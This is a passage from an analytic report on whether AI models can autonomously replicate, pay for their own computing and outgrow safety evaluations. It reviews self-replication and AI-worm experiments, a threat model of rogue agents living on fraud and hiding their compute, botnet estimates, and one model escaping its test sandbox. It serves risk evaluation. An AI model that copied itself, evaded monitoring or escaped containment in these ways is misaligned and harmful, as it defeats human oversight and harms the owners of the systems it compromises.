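A population grows only if the copies can also replicate. To test this, Air and colleagues saved each machine as a successful agent had left it, then started the new copy against another target. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of runs at the first step, 9% at the second, and 6% at the third. With one attempt at each step, a chain of three would therefore succeed about once in a thousand tries (0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06). With ten attempts at 9% each, however, a copy would have a 61% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent and nobody intervened.

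The team also ran one chain without saving and restarting anything. They rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, started Qwen3.6-27B on the first, and gave it one instruction. The model got into the second machine, installed itself, passed the instruction on and started the new copy. That copy did the same to the third machine, and the next copy did the same to the fourth. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers then stopped the chain, although the last copy was working and could have continued. Every machine had a powerful data-centre processor, and the researchers had arranged for each copy to find the next target under the same name, so no copy had to look for suitable hardware or pay for it.

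A month later, a team led from the University of Toronto tested spread through a larger and more varied network. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) connected 33 servers, workstations and household devices, isolated from the internet, and gave each one security weaknesses common in company networks. They then released a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. An open-weight model small enough to run on a single graphics processor (GPU) made the worm's decisions. In 15 seven-day runs, the worm gained control of an average of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 61.8% of the network. The longest line of descent reached seven generations, and the average was about five.

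Older worms exploit a fixed list of flaws and stop spreading when people repair them. This worm worked out a separate approach to each machine and revised that approach when it failed. It also read published warnings about three flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended, and used them to exploit those flaws. This is direct evidence of the fourth ARA ability, changing strategy, though only for one kind of problem.

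Earlier evaluations, including RepliBench, had treated models of this size as too weak to be a serious danger. Guan and colleagues think those models performed badly because they lacked technical knowledge, not because they reasoned poorly, so they built an elaborate scaffold that gave the model the right information when it needed it. If they are right, the earlier scores were low partly because of weak elicitation. However, the scaffold contained a good deal of human expertise, so the result applies to the model and scaffold together and does not show that the model could have designed such a scaffold itself.

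### Whether the copy is as able as the original

A copy of a program can replicate again only if it includes whatever enabled the original to replicate. For a language model, that means the weights, but in several of the most striking results, the agent installed another model's weights.

In the Palisade experiment, every successful Claude or GPT run copied Qwen3.5-122B instead of the agent's own model, because the developers keep the Claude and GPT weights on their own servers, where the agents had no access to them. The Qwen copy made by Claude Opus 4.6 could then be expected to succeed at Qwen's rate, which was 9% in the tests of the second step, rather than at Opus's 81%. The closed models showed that they have the skills to replicate, but the population they started would have been less capable than they were. To copy itself, a stolen closed model would need far better hardware than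 these targets had.

The worm installed the model on machines with a GPU, which could then carry on independently. On weaker devices, it installed only a small program that sent questions to an infected machine with a GPU and acted on the answers. The figure of 20.4 machines therefore includes every machine the worm copied itself to, even those that depended on a model elsewhere.

The same distinction matters even more for the study that drew the most attention in 2026, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, October 2026). Zhou and Freeman, who both work at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, studied whether small models could spread through cheap household devices. In their main test, they set up eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices, with no outside connection, and placed a worm on one of them. GLM-5.2, an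 open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, got a working language model running on all eight machines in four of five trials. In the fifth, it reached seven, according to 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事*, a Chinese account of the study.

GLM-5.2 was too large to run on any of those devices. It ran on a separate server and directed the installation of Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, as the Taiwanese reporter 林 (2026) explains in *Anthropic測AI跨裝置複製，電視盒與雲端實驗各做到哪一步？*. Three of the smaller models that the researchers put in charge, with between 9 and about 80 billion parameters, failed to set up a single working device, and Llama 3.1 8B would be unlikely to do better. Switching off the server running GLM-5.2 would have stopped the spread, whereas Zhou and Freeman warn about a replicator with no central point to switch off.

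The researchers also tested how much a small model can do and how little hardware it needs. A model with 9 billion parameters got Llama 3.1 8B running on eight of nine types of hardware, from a hobbyist's circuit board to a gaming PC. In another test, they bought 15 Android TV boxes at about $55 each, connected them, and divided a model of 26 billion parameters among them because no single box had enough memory for it. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, or 100,000 tokens in about three days. People did all the setup for this demonstration, so it shows that a model can run on such hardware, but not that a model could install itself there.

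According to 爱范儿's *AI学会“寄生繁殖”了，Anthropic用15台破电视盒子养活大模型* (2026), models that can copy themselves are too large for the devices, and models that fit on the devices are not yet capable enough. Zhou and Freeman estimated that a model small enough to fit would be capable enough by the end of 2026 if small models kept improving at their past rate of 13.7 points a year on an index of general capability.

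They call the estimate rough, and it could be wrong in either direction. It assumes that general capability predicts skill at replication, which has some support from the Fudan experiment, where only models above a certain general score copied themselves. But the Toronto worm's scaffold let it replicate using a model that needs only one GPU, so the necessary ability may have arrived earlier than the trend suggests. Replication could also come later than the trend suggests, because a model that matches GLM-5.2 on an index could still run too slowly on a set of TV boxes to be useful.

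### Notes passed from one generation to the next

The Anthropic study suggests that testing a single fresh agent can understate what a series of agents can do. Zhou and Freeman had Qwen3.5-9B try to get a model running on unfamiliar devices. When an agent reached a dead end, the scaffold started a new one and gave it the earlier agent's notes, including the error messages it had met and the methods it had tried. They ran six generations this way. The first succeeded in 45% of cases and later ones in between 61% and 84%, according to 量子位.

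In the notation C(m, b), the model m kept the same weights while the budget b grew, because later agents had more to work with. An evaluator who tested only the first generation would have correctly measured 45% but underestimated what the same weights could do a few generations later. Unlike a better scaffold or a larger token limit, this improvement did not need a human to supply it.

It is unclear how far this would carry over to a spreading population. Notes about one type of device help most on that type, so a copy that met an unfamiliar device would benefit less. Copies on different networks would also need a way to exchange notes, and their messages might give them away. The researchers also let the small model consult Claude Opus 4.8, but this made no difference. According to 量子位, the small model did not understand its difficulties well enough to ask useful questions.

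### Easy targets, instructions and missing defenders

The Anthropic study drew sharp criticism. Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the operating system Rocky Linux and head of the software company CIQ, wrote that it was "engineered to succeed" and still failed to demonstrate what its title suggests. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports three of his reasons: the researchers' own software started the AI programs, the programs were explicitly instructed to spread, and the target machines required no password. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) lists similar objections from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and from Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register, a technology news site. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, viewed the study more favourably, as a reminder to watch for capability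 thresholds.

Of Kurtzer's objections, the one about the instructions is the weakest if the question is what models can do. A capability evaluation has to tell the model what to attempt, and a criminal would do the same. Whether a model would try to replicate unprompted is a separate question. Air and colleagues cite some evidence from an earlier experiment, in which more than half of the models tested tried to copy themselves when they were under pressure in their work and had access to a group of servers.

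The missing passwords matter more. Zhou and Freeman acknowledge this limit and call their result an upper bound on success in the real world. That is accurate for the difficulty of the targets, since few real devices could be easier to enter, but it does not account for other factors that affect success. Someone using a stronger model, or GLM-5.2 with a better scaffold, might succeed against harder targets. The estimate is also imprecise because four successes in five trials are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 38% to 96%. As 林 notes, security researchers at Unit 42 found that some real TV boxes also leave the factory without password protection, and criminals have already exploited this.

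The Palisade targets had easily found flaws that exposed their passwords. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes outside experts who found the result less dramatic than it sounded because the researchers had tested the models on deliberately vulnerable systems. The strongest closed models, though, no longer seem to be limited mainly by a need for easy targets. Air and colleagues mention an incident in which Claude Mythos Preview found and exploited real vulnerabilities and escaped the closed environment where Anthropic was testing it. It did not copy any weights, so the incident is stronger evidence that it can break into systems than that it can replicate.

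The objection that the researchers' software started the programs is about how much of the process the model did itself. In the Anthropic test, the software checked that each new installation worked before starting the next agent. A model that had to do its own checking might sometimes move on from a copy that did not work. The objection also applies to most of the Palisade runs, in which the researchers restarted the process at each step, but not to the chain across four countries, where the model started every new copy itself. In a variant where the agent had to launch its successor as well as install it, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 2 of 32 runs.

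The absence of opponents is a more serious gap than any on Kurtzer's list. The Palisade targets had no defensive layers. Guan and colleagues gave their worm no means of hiding, so that nobody could turn it into a weapon, which means we can't tell from their runs how long a worm that did hide would last. Copying a model also means moving several gigabytes of data, which would be unusual for a television box, and an internet provider watching for it could notice. Real defenders would not necessarily win, but they would keep changing which methods work, and none of these experiments tested whether a model could keep up.

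Zhou and Freeman draw a cautious conclusion from their results: "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" (quoted in Saxton, 2026, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*). But in the experiments, open-weight Qwen models copied their own weights to machines they had broken into, and one chain of copies continued without help. Self-replication, narrowly defined, has therefore already happened, though the models still lack the resources and resilience that would turn it into ARA.

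### Time horizons as indirect evidence

No experiment covers the whole of ARA, so evaluators can also use time horizons to judge whether a model is good enough at long tasks in general. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon to be "at least" 16 hours. In November 2026, METR reported that public models reached up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on a new set of harder tasks.

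To use a model's time horizon as evidence about replication, we need to know how long the steps of replication would take a person. 量子位 estimates that installing a language model on an unfamiliar machine can take a programmer several hours. A model with a horizon of 27 hours should therefore manage that step fairly often, which agrees with the experiments. GPT-5, whose horizon is just over two hours, never produced a working copy in the Palisade test. Time horizons and replication results agree in these cases, but only loosely. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in a third of its runs with a scaffold that divided the work between two agents, and a time horizon measured with a different scaffold would not have predicted that.

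To replicate, an agent also has to succeed at every step. An agent that had to complete five tasks in a row, each as long as its time horizon and with no chance to repair a failure, would succeed about 3% of the time. Many steps in replication are shorter than that, and an agent can usually try again, so the real success rate would be higher. Mistakes that can't be undone would lower it, for instance if a careless copy alerts the owner of a machine and this leads to the discovery of the other copies.

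METR's tasks also do not resemble every part of ARA. The 27-hour figure comes from problems whose answers a program can check, whereas an agent trying to stay in business has to judge for itself whether a customer is satisfied, whether an account is about to be closed, or when to abandon a source of income. Surviving for a year might consist of hundreds of small tasks, each well within the horizon of current models, and still require a consistency over time that no single task measures. A long horizon therefore makes it hard to argue that a model is too weak for ARA, but it does not show that the model is capable of it.

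### Evidence on each of the four abilities

Installing an open-source language model on a rented server was one of the harder tasks in 2023, and a model with 9 billion parameters can now do something similar on most kinds of hardware. Evaluators can therefore no longer rule out ARA for a current model by arguing that it can't install copies. They have to argue either that it can't support itself or that it can't survive opposition, and the replication experiments provide the least evidence about those abilities.

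| ARA ability | Evidence from the experiments | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Earn money | None of the experiments in which an agent made working copies required it to earn anything. | Whether a model could cover its own costs, which needs separate evidence. |
| Turn money or other assets into computing power | AISI found models consistently good at component tasks such as using the websites of computing providers. In the tests by Air and colleagues and Guan and colleagues, agents took over machines instead of renting them. | Whether agents could keep renting machines under false or missing identities, or take over well-defended ones. |
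| Set up weights and scaffold on new machines, and improve itself | Pan and colleagues recorded copying by 11 of 32 agents onto machines they could already use. Open-weight models in the tests by Air and colleagues broke in and copied their own weights in up to 33% of runs. In the study by Zhou and Freeman, notes from earlier agents raised success at installation from 45% to as much as 84%. | Copying of a closed model's own weights, copying onto defended machines, and any improvement to the weights themselves. |
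| Notice when a strategy fails and try another | The worm built by Guan and colleagues revised its approach to each machine for seven days, and used flaws that became public after the model's training. | Adaptation over months, in business as well as in break-ins, and against people who are trying to shut the copies down. |

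## Could a model pay for its own copies, and how many could there be?

A copy on a rented server stops running if its rent isn't paid. The second premise, that a population of copies can grow large before its money runs out or someone stops it, therefore depends on the copies' income as well as their skill at installing new copies. For the population to grow, a copy has to earn more than it costs to run, and new copies have to appear faster than people remove old ones.

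### The growth condition

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a copy runs on a processor rented for $2 an hour, or $48 a day. It earns $60 a day, and setting up a new copy costs $120. Each copy then has $12 left a day, so ten copies can together pay for one more each day. The population grows by 10% a day and doubles in about a week.

If each copy earns $47 instead, the population shrinks by about 2% a day, because without savings, 48 copies earn only enough to keep 47 running. Shutdowns can also cancel out growth. If each copy earns $60 but defenders find and shut down a tenth of the copies every day, the new copies only replace the lost ones.

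Let e be a copy's daily earnings, c its daily running cost, s the cost of setting up a new copy, and d the fraction of copies that defenders remove each day. As long as the copies cover their running costs, the population grows each day by roughly

(e − c) / s − d.

It therefore grows only if e is greater than c + s × d. Removals act like an extra running cost, because each copy has to save up for a successor before someone shuts it down. A copy has to earn more than $49.20 a day if defenders remove 1% of copies a day, and more than $60 if they remove 10%.

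Small differences in earnings greatly change the number of copies. The table starts with 100 copies and assumes that nobody removes any and that customers never run out.

| Daily earnings per copy | Daily change in population | Copies after 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| $47 | −2.1% | 15 |
| $49 | +0.8% | 211 |
| $54 | +5% | about 8,100 |
| $60 | +10% | about 530,000 |

The last figure is not a forecast, since that many copies would need $25 million a day and something would stop them before then. But the table shows that an evaluator could conclude little from a test of earnings. If the test found earnings of $50 a day, with a margin of error of $4, the population could nearly die out or grow eightyfold.

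The evaluator also has no control over c. If the rent fell from $48 to $46 a day, a population earning $47 a day per copy would start to grow, even though the model had not changed. A test that had found the model unable to support itself would then be out of date.

### Whether agents can make a profit

Most of the recent evidence comes from simulated businesses. *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) had 15 leading models each run a shop that buys from suppliers and sells to business customers abroad. The researchers, most of them at Alibaba, took the products, prices and delivery times from real listings on the company's trading site. Each agent chose what to stock, set prices, applied for permits and answered customers, while tariffs and competitors' prices changed. It paid a fixed overhead every day, even when it sold nothing.

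The shops' average final worth ranged from $20,856 with the weakest model to $188,488 with the strongest. The strongest models more than doubled their starting capital, but 51% of all runs lost money, and only four of the 15 models kept their capital intact in every run.

The 51% figure is less reassuring than it looks, because a population would consist of copies of one model, and whoever started it could pick a good one. The population could also survive losses in some runs. If successful copies paid the rent of unsuccessful ones, only the average profit would matter. Even if each copy had to cover its own costs, the unlucky ones would shut down and the others could still multiply.

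The best strategy that human experts designed for the simulation earned more than twice what the best model earned on average. That strategy is a computer program that uses only information the agents could also obtain. Someone who wrote a similar program for a real market could include it in a model's scaffold, so the gap may not provide a safety margin.

In *CoffeeBench* (2026), eight newer models each ran a coffee roaster in a simulated economy. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made $15,900 and GPT-6 Astra $14,400. Claude Opus 5.5 came next with about a third as much, and Gemini 3.8 Flash lost money. Opus sold about as much coffee as Sonnet but made less mainly because its gross margin was 24%, compared with Sonnet's 52%.

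The two leaders are closed models, so a population of copies could run on them only if someone stole the weights or the model copied them out. GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose developers usually publish their models' weights, earned less than a simple rule-based roaster. The open models that anyone could deploy to act on their own today may therefore earn much less than the best models can.

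Six of the eight models also earned less when they used less reasoning, and the two leaders lost the most. Reasoning uses computing power, which a copy has to pay for, so a copy that reasoned less to save money would probably lose some of its income too. Because the earnings e and the running cost c are linked, an evaluator would need to measure them together. The agents in *Business Arena* paid shop costs such as storage, shipping and commissions. A replicating copy would also have to pay for its own computing out of what remained.

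Real trading has produced less evidence. In 2025, Anthropic let Claude manage a small automated shop in its office for about a month. Claude sold some goods below cost, let employees talk it into discounts, and lost money. A second phase, which Anthropic described that December, went better with newer models and better tools. But people stocked the shelves in both phases, and the shop had premises, a bank account and the backing of a company.

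The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) gave agents freelance projects that people had already been paid to complete. The best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of them. That result is more than a year old and probably far too low for current models, which can complete much longer tasks.

None of these tests measured how much money a copy would have left after paying for its own computing if no person lent it a name or a bank account. But they make it hard to argue that e must be well below c, because the best models already run a simulated business at a profit, and the growth condition requires only a small profit. Crime might earn more than any of the businesses tested, but researchers cannot measure that by letting an agent defraud people.

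### A population that lives on fraud

METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (Clymer, Wijk and Barnes, 2024) estimated how large a criminal population of AI agents could become. In its scenario, agents running on published, stolen or escaped weights spread across many hidden sites so that the authorities cannot shut them all down, and eventually use their numbers to do damage. The report found no decisive barrier to a population that could do the work of thousands or even millions of people.

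The revenue estimate uses business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals pose as a manager or supplier and persuade a company to pay them. If agents took 5% of this market, they would collect hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The 5% is an assumption, and no experiment has shown that agents could achieve it. But the estimate does show that a population of agents would not need to dominate even one kind of fraud to have a large income.

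Agents have no legal identity, which could make it hard for them to rent or buy processors. Clymer, Wijk and Barnes thought that agents could probably get past basic identity checks by using shell companies. They estimated that gaming graphics cards, which anyone can buy in a shop, made up about 10% of the computing power then available for running AI models.

Suppose the agents collect $200 million a year and each copy needs one H100, an Nvidia data-centre processor. At the invented rent of $48 a day, an H100 costs about $17,500 a year, so the agents could rent about 11,400 of them. The population would then stop growing, because another copy would add to the rent without adding to the income. It could grow further only if the agents took a larger share of the market or found another source of money.

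The three researchers disagreed about whether relatively weak agents would ever get past the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, which would cost about $175 million a year at the same rent. If 5% of the market is worth $200 million, agents that captured that share could rent more than 10,000, while a 2% share would pay for only about 4,600. Settling the disagreement would require knowing how good weak agents are at fraud when they compete with human criminals and face companies trying to prevent it.

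Either number would be far more than a safety test provides. In the earlier invented example, a population crossed the danger threshold once it had $1 million of computing. A population earning $200 million a year would make that in about two days. So even if the true plateau were a small fraction of this estimate, a bound based on what ordinary users can afford would not cover it.

### Two million cheap devices

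A copy on hijacked hardware does not need an income, because the owner pays for electricity and internet. Zhou and Freeman also calculated what a large population of copies on cheap household devices would amount to, using the example of Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices under one operator's control). At its peak, Kimwolf had infected more than two million devices, mostly off-brand Android TV boxes and cheap routers, according to 量子位.

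A 26-billion-parameter model needed 15 TV boxes to run, so two million boxes could hold about 133,000 copies. 量子位 puts their combined output at 80,000 tokens a second, about what 40 H100s would produce.

The figure of 80,000 tokens a second does not match the speed the researchers measured. At 0.39 tokens a second each, 133,000 copies would produce about 52,000 tokens a second. Each copy would need to produce about 0.6 tokens a second to reach 80,000. If 40 H100s produce 80,000 tokens a second, or 2,000 each, then only 26 would be needed to produce the lower total.

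The discrepancy makes little difference to the conclusion. Renting 40 H100s at $48 a day each would cost $1,920 a day, which many small companies could afford. The botnet would have 133,000 copies but less than a two-hundredth of the computing power over which the METR researchers disagreed. Each copy would produce about 34,000 tokens a day, so it would need about a month for a task that required writing a million tokens. The number of copies is therefore a poor measure of a population's computing budget, and an evaluator also needs to know how fast the copies run.

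Smaller models run faster but can do less. Saxton tried a model with 1 billion parameters on a single-board computer with 4 GB of memory, the same amount as each TV box. It wrote about 13 tokens a second, more than 30 times as fast as the 15 boxes together. But it tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list of three devices it was allowed to control. That speed would be of little use to a population of models that could not reliably follow a short list.

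The botnet would also take time to build. Nolan reports that Anthropic expects the number of infected devices would double every few days. According to *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026), a summary by the security company Red Code, preparing devices to run a model would take 71 to 150 hours with the 26-billion-parameter model and 28 to 51 hours with Qwen3.5-9B.

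If a copy of the larger model needs that long to produce another, the population doubles every three to six days. Growing from one copy to 133,000 takes 17 doublings, or seven to fifteen weeks, even if the copies never run short of targets. Defenders could keep the population constant by removing between a tenth and a fifth of the copies every day.

Defenders might not have to find many devices, since a copy spread over 15 devices depends on all of them. If owners or internet providers disconnected 1% of the devices each day, about 14% of the copies would lose at least one device that day. A copy could survive by quickly replacing the lost device, but it would need spare devices nearby and a way to detect the failure.

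### Limits to growth

Hardware is a bigger obstacle for the largest models than for those that fit on household devices. Watkins, a security expert interviewed by Live Science, thinks a model as powerful as Mythos cannot feasibly replicate currently because it needs too many resources. Nolan reports that some leading models may have more than 5 trillion parameters. At half a byte each, 5 trillion parameters would take up 2.5 terabytes, more than the memory of 31 H100s. At $48 a day per chip, one working copy would cost about $1,500 a day.

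However, one installation of a large model can run many agents at once, just as a developer's servers answer many customers. The rent per agent could then be much lower than $1,500, if there were enough profitable work for all of them. A population might start with a few large installations and add agents before adding hardware. Counting sets of weights would then understate its size, whereas the number of copies on the TV boxes makes that population look stronger than it is.

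A general shortage of processors would slow growth by raising prices. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, as summarised by Clark, expects computing power to become more expensive as AI improves, because a better model can earn more money with the same chip. If he is right, lawful companies would bid up the rent. A company that could make $60 a day from a processor would be willing to pay almost that much to rent it, so a copy earning $60 a day would have hardly anything left to pay for a successor.

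Lawful AI would compete with the copies for customers as well as chips. A company's agents could offer the same freelance services with a contract, a reputation and often a better model, which would push prices down. This competition could keep a population small even if its copies were excellent workers, because they would have to outperform other AI systems, not just people.

Crime weakens this limit, because lawful companies do not compete for the proceeds of fraud, and copies running on hijacked processors pay no rent. The copies would still compete with human criminals, who can use the same open-weight models and already have accomplices and ways to launder money. Watkins considers attackers who use AI a more immediate worry than AI systems roaming the internet on their own.

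The market for crime is also limited. A commenter on *personality self replicators*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, points out that fraud, theft and blackmail are a small part of the economy compared with lawful trade, and expects most self-replicating agents to support themselves by trade that people would welcome. That may be right about the majority, but a small part of the economy can still pay for a great deal of computing, as the METR estimate shows. Money from honest work also matters as much as money from fraud to an evaluator trying to bound a model's abilities, since both buy processors.

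The height of the plateau then depends on how quickly income per copy falls as the population grows. The first agents to attempt a fraud could choose the easiest victims. Later ones would find that some companies had begun to confirm payments by telephone, and would have to share the remaining victims with thousands of other copies. Multiplying one agent's earnings by a million would therefore overestimate the population's income. Agents that could move to a new business when the old one stopped paying would raise the plateau, so an evaluator would also need to know how well they adapt.

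Detection reduces the population directly, by raising d. Experts interviewed by Live Science said that moving hundreds of gigabytes through a company's network would produce a lot of suspicious traffic. Red Code recommends watching for long-running AI workloads on consumer devices and for devices that unexpectedly start communicating with each other. Decoy devices could capture the software that the copies install. Britain has tried to reduce the number of easy targets with a law, mentioned by 量子位, that bans weak default passwords on connected devices.

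Copies could avoid some of this monitoring. Zhou and Freeman note that a worm could download its weights from a public site instead of carrying them from one victim to the next, and such a download may look like any other. Clymer, Wijk and Barnes consulted experts and concluded that agents could probably hide most of their computing clusters if they competently used known methods for staying anonymous.

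Staying hidden is harder for agents that also have to earn money, because they must deal with customers or victims, payment companies and suppliers of computing power, any of whom might report them. Copies with the same weights may also write similar messages or make similar mistakes, so discovering one could help investigators find many others. In the first example, a population that grew by 10% a day would go from 100 copies to 10,000 in about seven weeks. If investigators removed 5% of the copies each day, this would take more than three months, and no test of an agent's earnings measures whether the copies could stay in business that long.

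## What can many copies with more time do that one tested copy cannot?

The size of a population of copies matters to an evaluator only if extra copies and extra time let the same model do more. Evaluators can test this third premise while holding the weights fixed. A population can use its computing power to make many separate attempts at a task, work longer on one attempt, or divide the task among its members.

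### Many attempts at the same task

Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of completing a dangerous task each time it tries. An evaluator who runs it 20 times will see no success about 98% of the time, since 0.999²⁰ is about 0.98. At 95% confidence, 20 failures rule out only success rates above about 14%, because an agent with a 14% success rate would still fail all 20 attempts about 5% of the time. If ten thousand copies each tried once, the chance of at least one success would be more than 99.99%.

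Extra test runs close this gap very slowly. By Kaur's reasoning, n runs without a success rule out success rates above roughly 3/n. The rate has to be below roughly 0.05/N for a population that makes N attempts to have less than a 5% chance of succeeding at least once. The evaluator therefore needs about 60 test runs without a success for every attempt the population will make. For 10,000 attempts, that is 600,000 runs, which would cost $6 million for one task at the $10 that AISI paid on average for a long cyber run.

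Irregular, a firm that has worked with AISI, proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If each run costs $10 and 0.1% of runs succeed, one success costs $10,000 on average. An evaluator who does 20 runs spends $200.

This arithmetic assumes that the attempts are independent, that the copies can recognise a success, and that failures carry no penalty. Attempts by copies of one model can easily fail to be independent, because the copies share blind spots. An average success rate of 0.1% might mean that one attempt in a thousand succeeds against every target, or that every attempt succeeds against one target in a thousand and none succeeds against the rest. In the second case, ten thousand attempts on one particular power company would probably all fail, but copies willing to rob anyone would still find a victim.

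If the copies cannot recognise a success, they gain nothing from having produced one. Ten thousand attempts with a 0.1% success rate will produce about ten successes. Suppose the copies have a check that passes every success but also passes 1% of the failures. About 110 attempts will pass, and only about ten of those will work. If the copies can act on just one, they have about a 9% chance of picking one that works, and making more attempts does not raise that chance.

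Damaging failures also limit the overall chance of success. If one failure in 50 causes the whole effort to be discovered and ended, the chance of succeeding first is about 5%, no matter how many copies are available to try.

Searching software for unknown flaws comes closest to meeting all three assumptions. The copies can examine a program on their own machines, test whether a suspected flaw is real, and fail without anyone noticing. Email fraud partly meets them because the victims are separate and a payment is unmistakable, but complaints alert other companies. Stealing weights from a well-guarded developer is a much worse fit, since a failed attempt may lead the developer to block that route. Designing a biological weapon is also a much worse fit, because nobody can check a design without laboratory work, and each failed experiment uses up time and materials.

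Researchers had already seen in much weaker models that recognising success matters. METR (2026) notes that AlphaCode, an early programming system, solved almost no problems with one try but over 15% with a thousand tries and over 30% with a million. In 2024, Brown and colleagues found that the share of problems with at least one correct answer kept rising as the number of answers grew ten-thousandfold. But without an automatic check, the usual methods of choosing among the answers stopped improving after several hundred answers.

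Current models have trouble judging some kinds of work. In November 2026 METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A thousand more designs might include a good one, but the models would need better judgement to find it.

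### Longer work on one attempt

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the token limit on cyber tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the strongest models' estimated time horizon from about two hours to about 14. AISI uses a stricter standard here than METR, requiring the model to succeed 80% of the time rather than 50%.

Long tasks take many tokens even when an agent makes few mistakes. For each of 289 cyber and software tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run with the time a skilled person would need. Token use rose almost in proportion to that time. An hour-long task took millions of tokens, and a week's work would take billions. A cap on tokens therefore limits the length of task a model can finish, whatever its ability.

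AISI's exercise The Last Ones simulates an attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. With up to 100 million, a later version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. It also finished Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. AISI thinks more tokens would probably raise performance further. Both networks were undefended, and the agents started with access to them, so the results show an ability to sustain a long technical task more than skill against an opponent.

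The gains vary widely on other kinds of tasks. McFadyen and colleagues also compared spending a fixed number of tokens on one long attempt with splitting them across ten shorter ones, counting the ten as a success if any of them worked. The results below are averages over six models.

| Benchmark | Models still improving at the largest budget | One long attempt | Ten shorter attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
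| TerminalBench (work on a computer's command line) | all six | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | mostly the newer ones | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | some | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | some | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | none | 50.1% | 78.4% |

A flat curve can wrongly suggest that a model has reached its limit. On HealthBench, giving a model more tokens for one attempt barely changed its score, but ten separate attempts at the same total cost added 28 points. A patient could benefit from that gain only by knowing which of the ten answers was good, whereas a copy trying to break into a computer would know immediately which attempt had worked.

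The advantage of separate attempts was smaller for newer models on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, the three newest models did slightly better with one long attempt. But that comparison used at most 30 million tokens, and larger budgets may again change which approach does better.

In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) gave four agents up to 100 million tokens on each of 14 problems that have no final answer, such as packing shapes into a small space. They compared the solutions in pairs and turned the results into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess.

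Each tenfold increase in the number of independent attempts adds 400 Elo points, whatever the problem. Suppose someone makes eleven attempts of equal quality and puts ten of them in one group. Each attempt is equally likely to be the best, so the group of ten contains the best one ten times out of eleven. Those ten-to-one odds correspond to 400 Elo points.

At first, the agents improved faster than they would have through repeated fresh starts, because they could build on their earlier work. By the end, all four were improving more slowly, so a fresh start would have gained more than continuing. On one packing problem, three sessions that split 100 million tokens beat a single long session by 264 points and ten short ones by 355, which means having the better solution about 82% and 89% of the time, respectively. The best human contestants, by contrast, kept improving for days on contest problems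 that both humans and agents attempted, and overtook the agents.

A model's Elo can rise steadily while the model stays below a danger threshold. If every attempt scores between 60 and 70, the best of a thousand will almost always beat a single attempt, but it will never exceed 70. No number of independent attempts would reach a threshold of 75.

METR (2026) found a similar limit when it had agents try to speed up the training of a small language model, the task in a public contest that people had already worked on for a long time. It estimated that each further 1% speedup cost about $2,500 in human labour. In six runs that cost more than $10,000, agents matched what people would have achieved for the same money only up to $3,000 at most. METR suggests that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement. If so, agents in a second run would look for the same kinds and find them already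 used up.

Two of the older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR measured their final programs again. The training times varied by chance, and the agents had kept the lucky measurements. More attempts would have made this worse by producing more lucky results. As The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out, METR's runs did not include Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, so newer agents may get further before they stall.

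Agents have also done better on some long projects than their measured time horizons suggested, though the results had faults. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by a METR researcher, describes agents that wrote a web browser or a compiler (a program that translates code for a machine), projects that would take people weeks or months. The projects had very clear specifications, so the agents could check their progress as they went.

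### Teams of hundreds and thousands

In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether smooth fluid motion can break down. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) proves that it can and includes a version of the proof that a computer can check. *Openai Uses 10,000 Agents to Pursue Navier-Stokes Proof* (Cole, 2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours and that the formal checking took another 17. The search alone took about 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of continuous work for one agent.

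According to ClawBeat's *OpenAI's secret model settles a $1M math problem* (2026), OpenAI put the computing cost in the millions of dollars. Few safety tests have the budget to spend that much on one task. An ordinary test, with a few dozen runs of a single agent, would almost certainly have led evaluators to conclude that the model could not solve the problem.

The result does not show how much the team's size contributed, because the model was also considerably stronger than GPT-6 Astra, the company's best public model at the time. Separating the two effects would require running a much smaller team of the same model on the same problem. Mathematics also suits a large team unusually well, since a computer can check a proof and a failed idea wastes only computing power.

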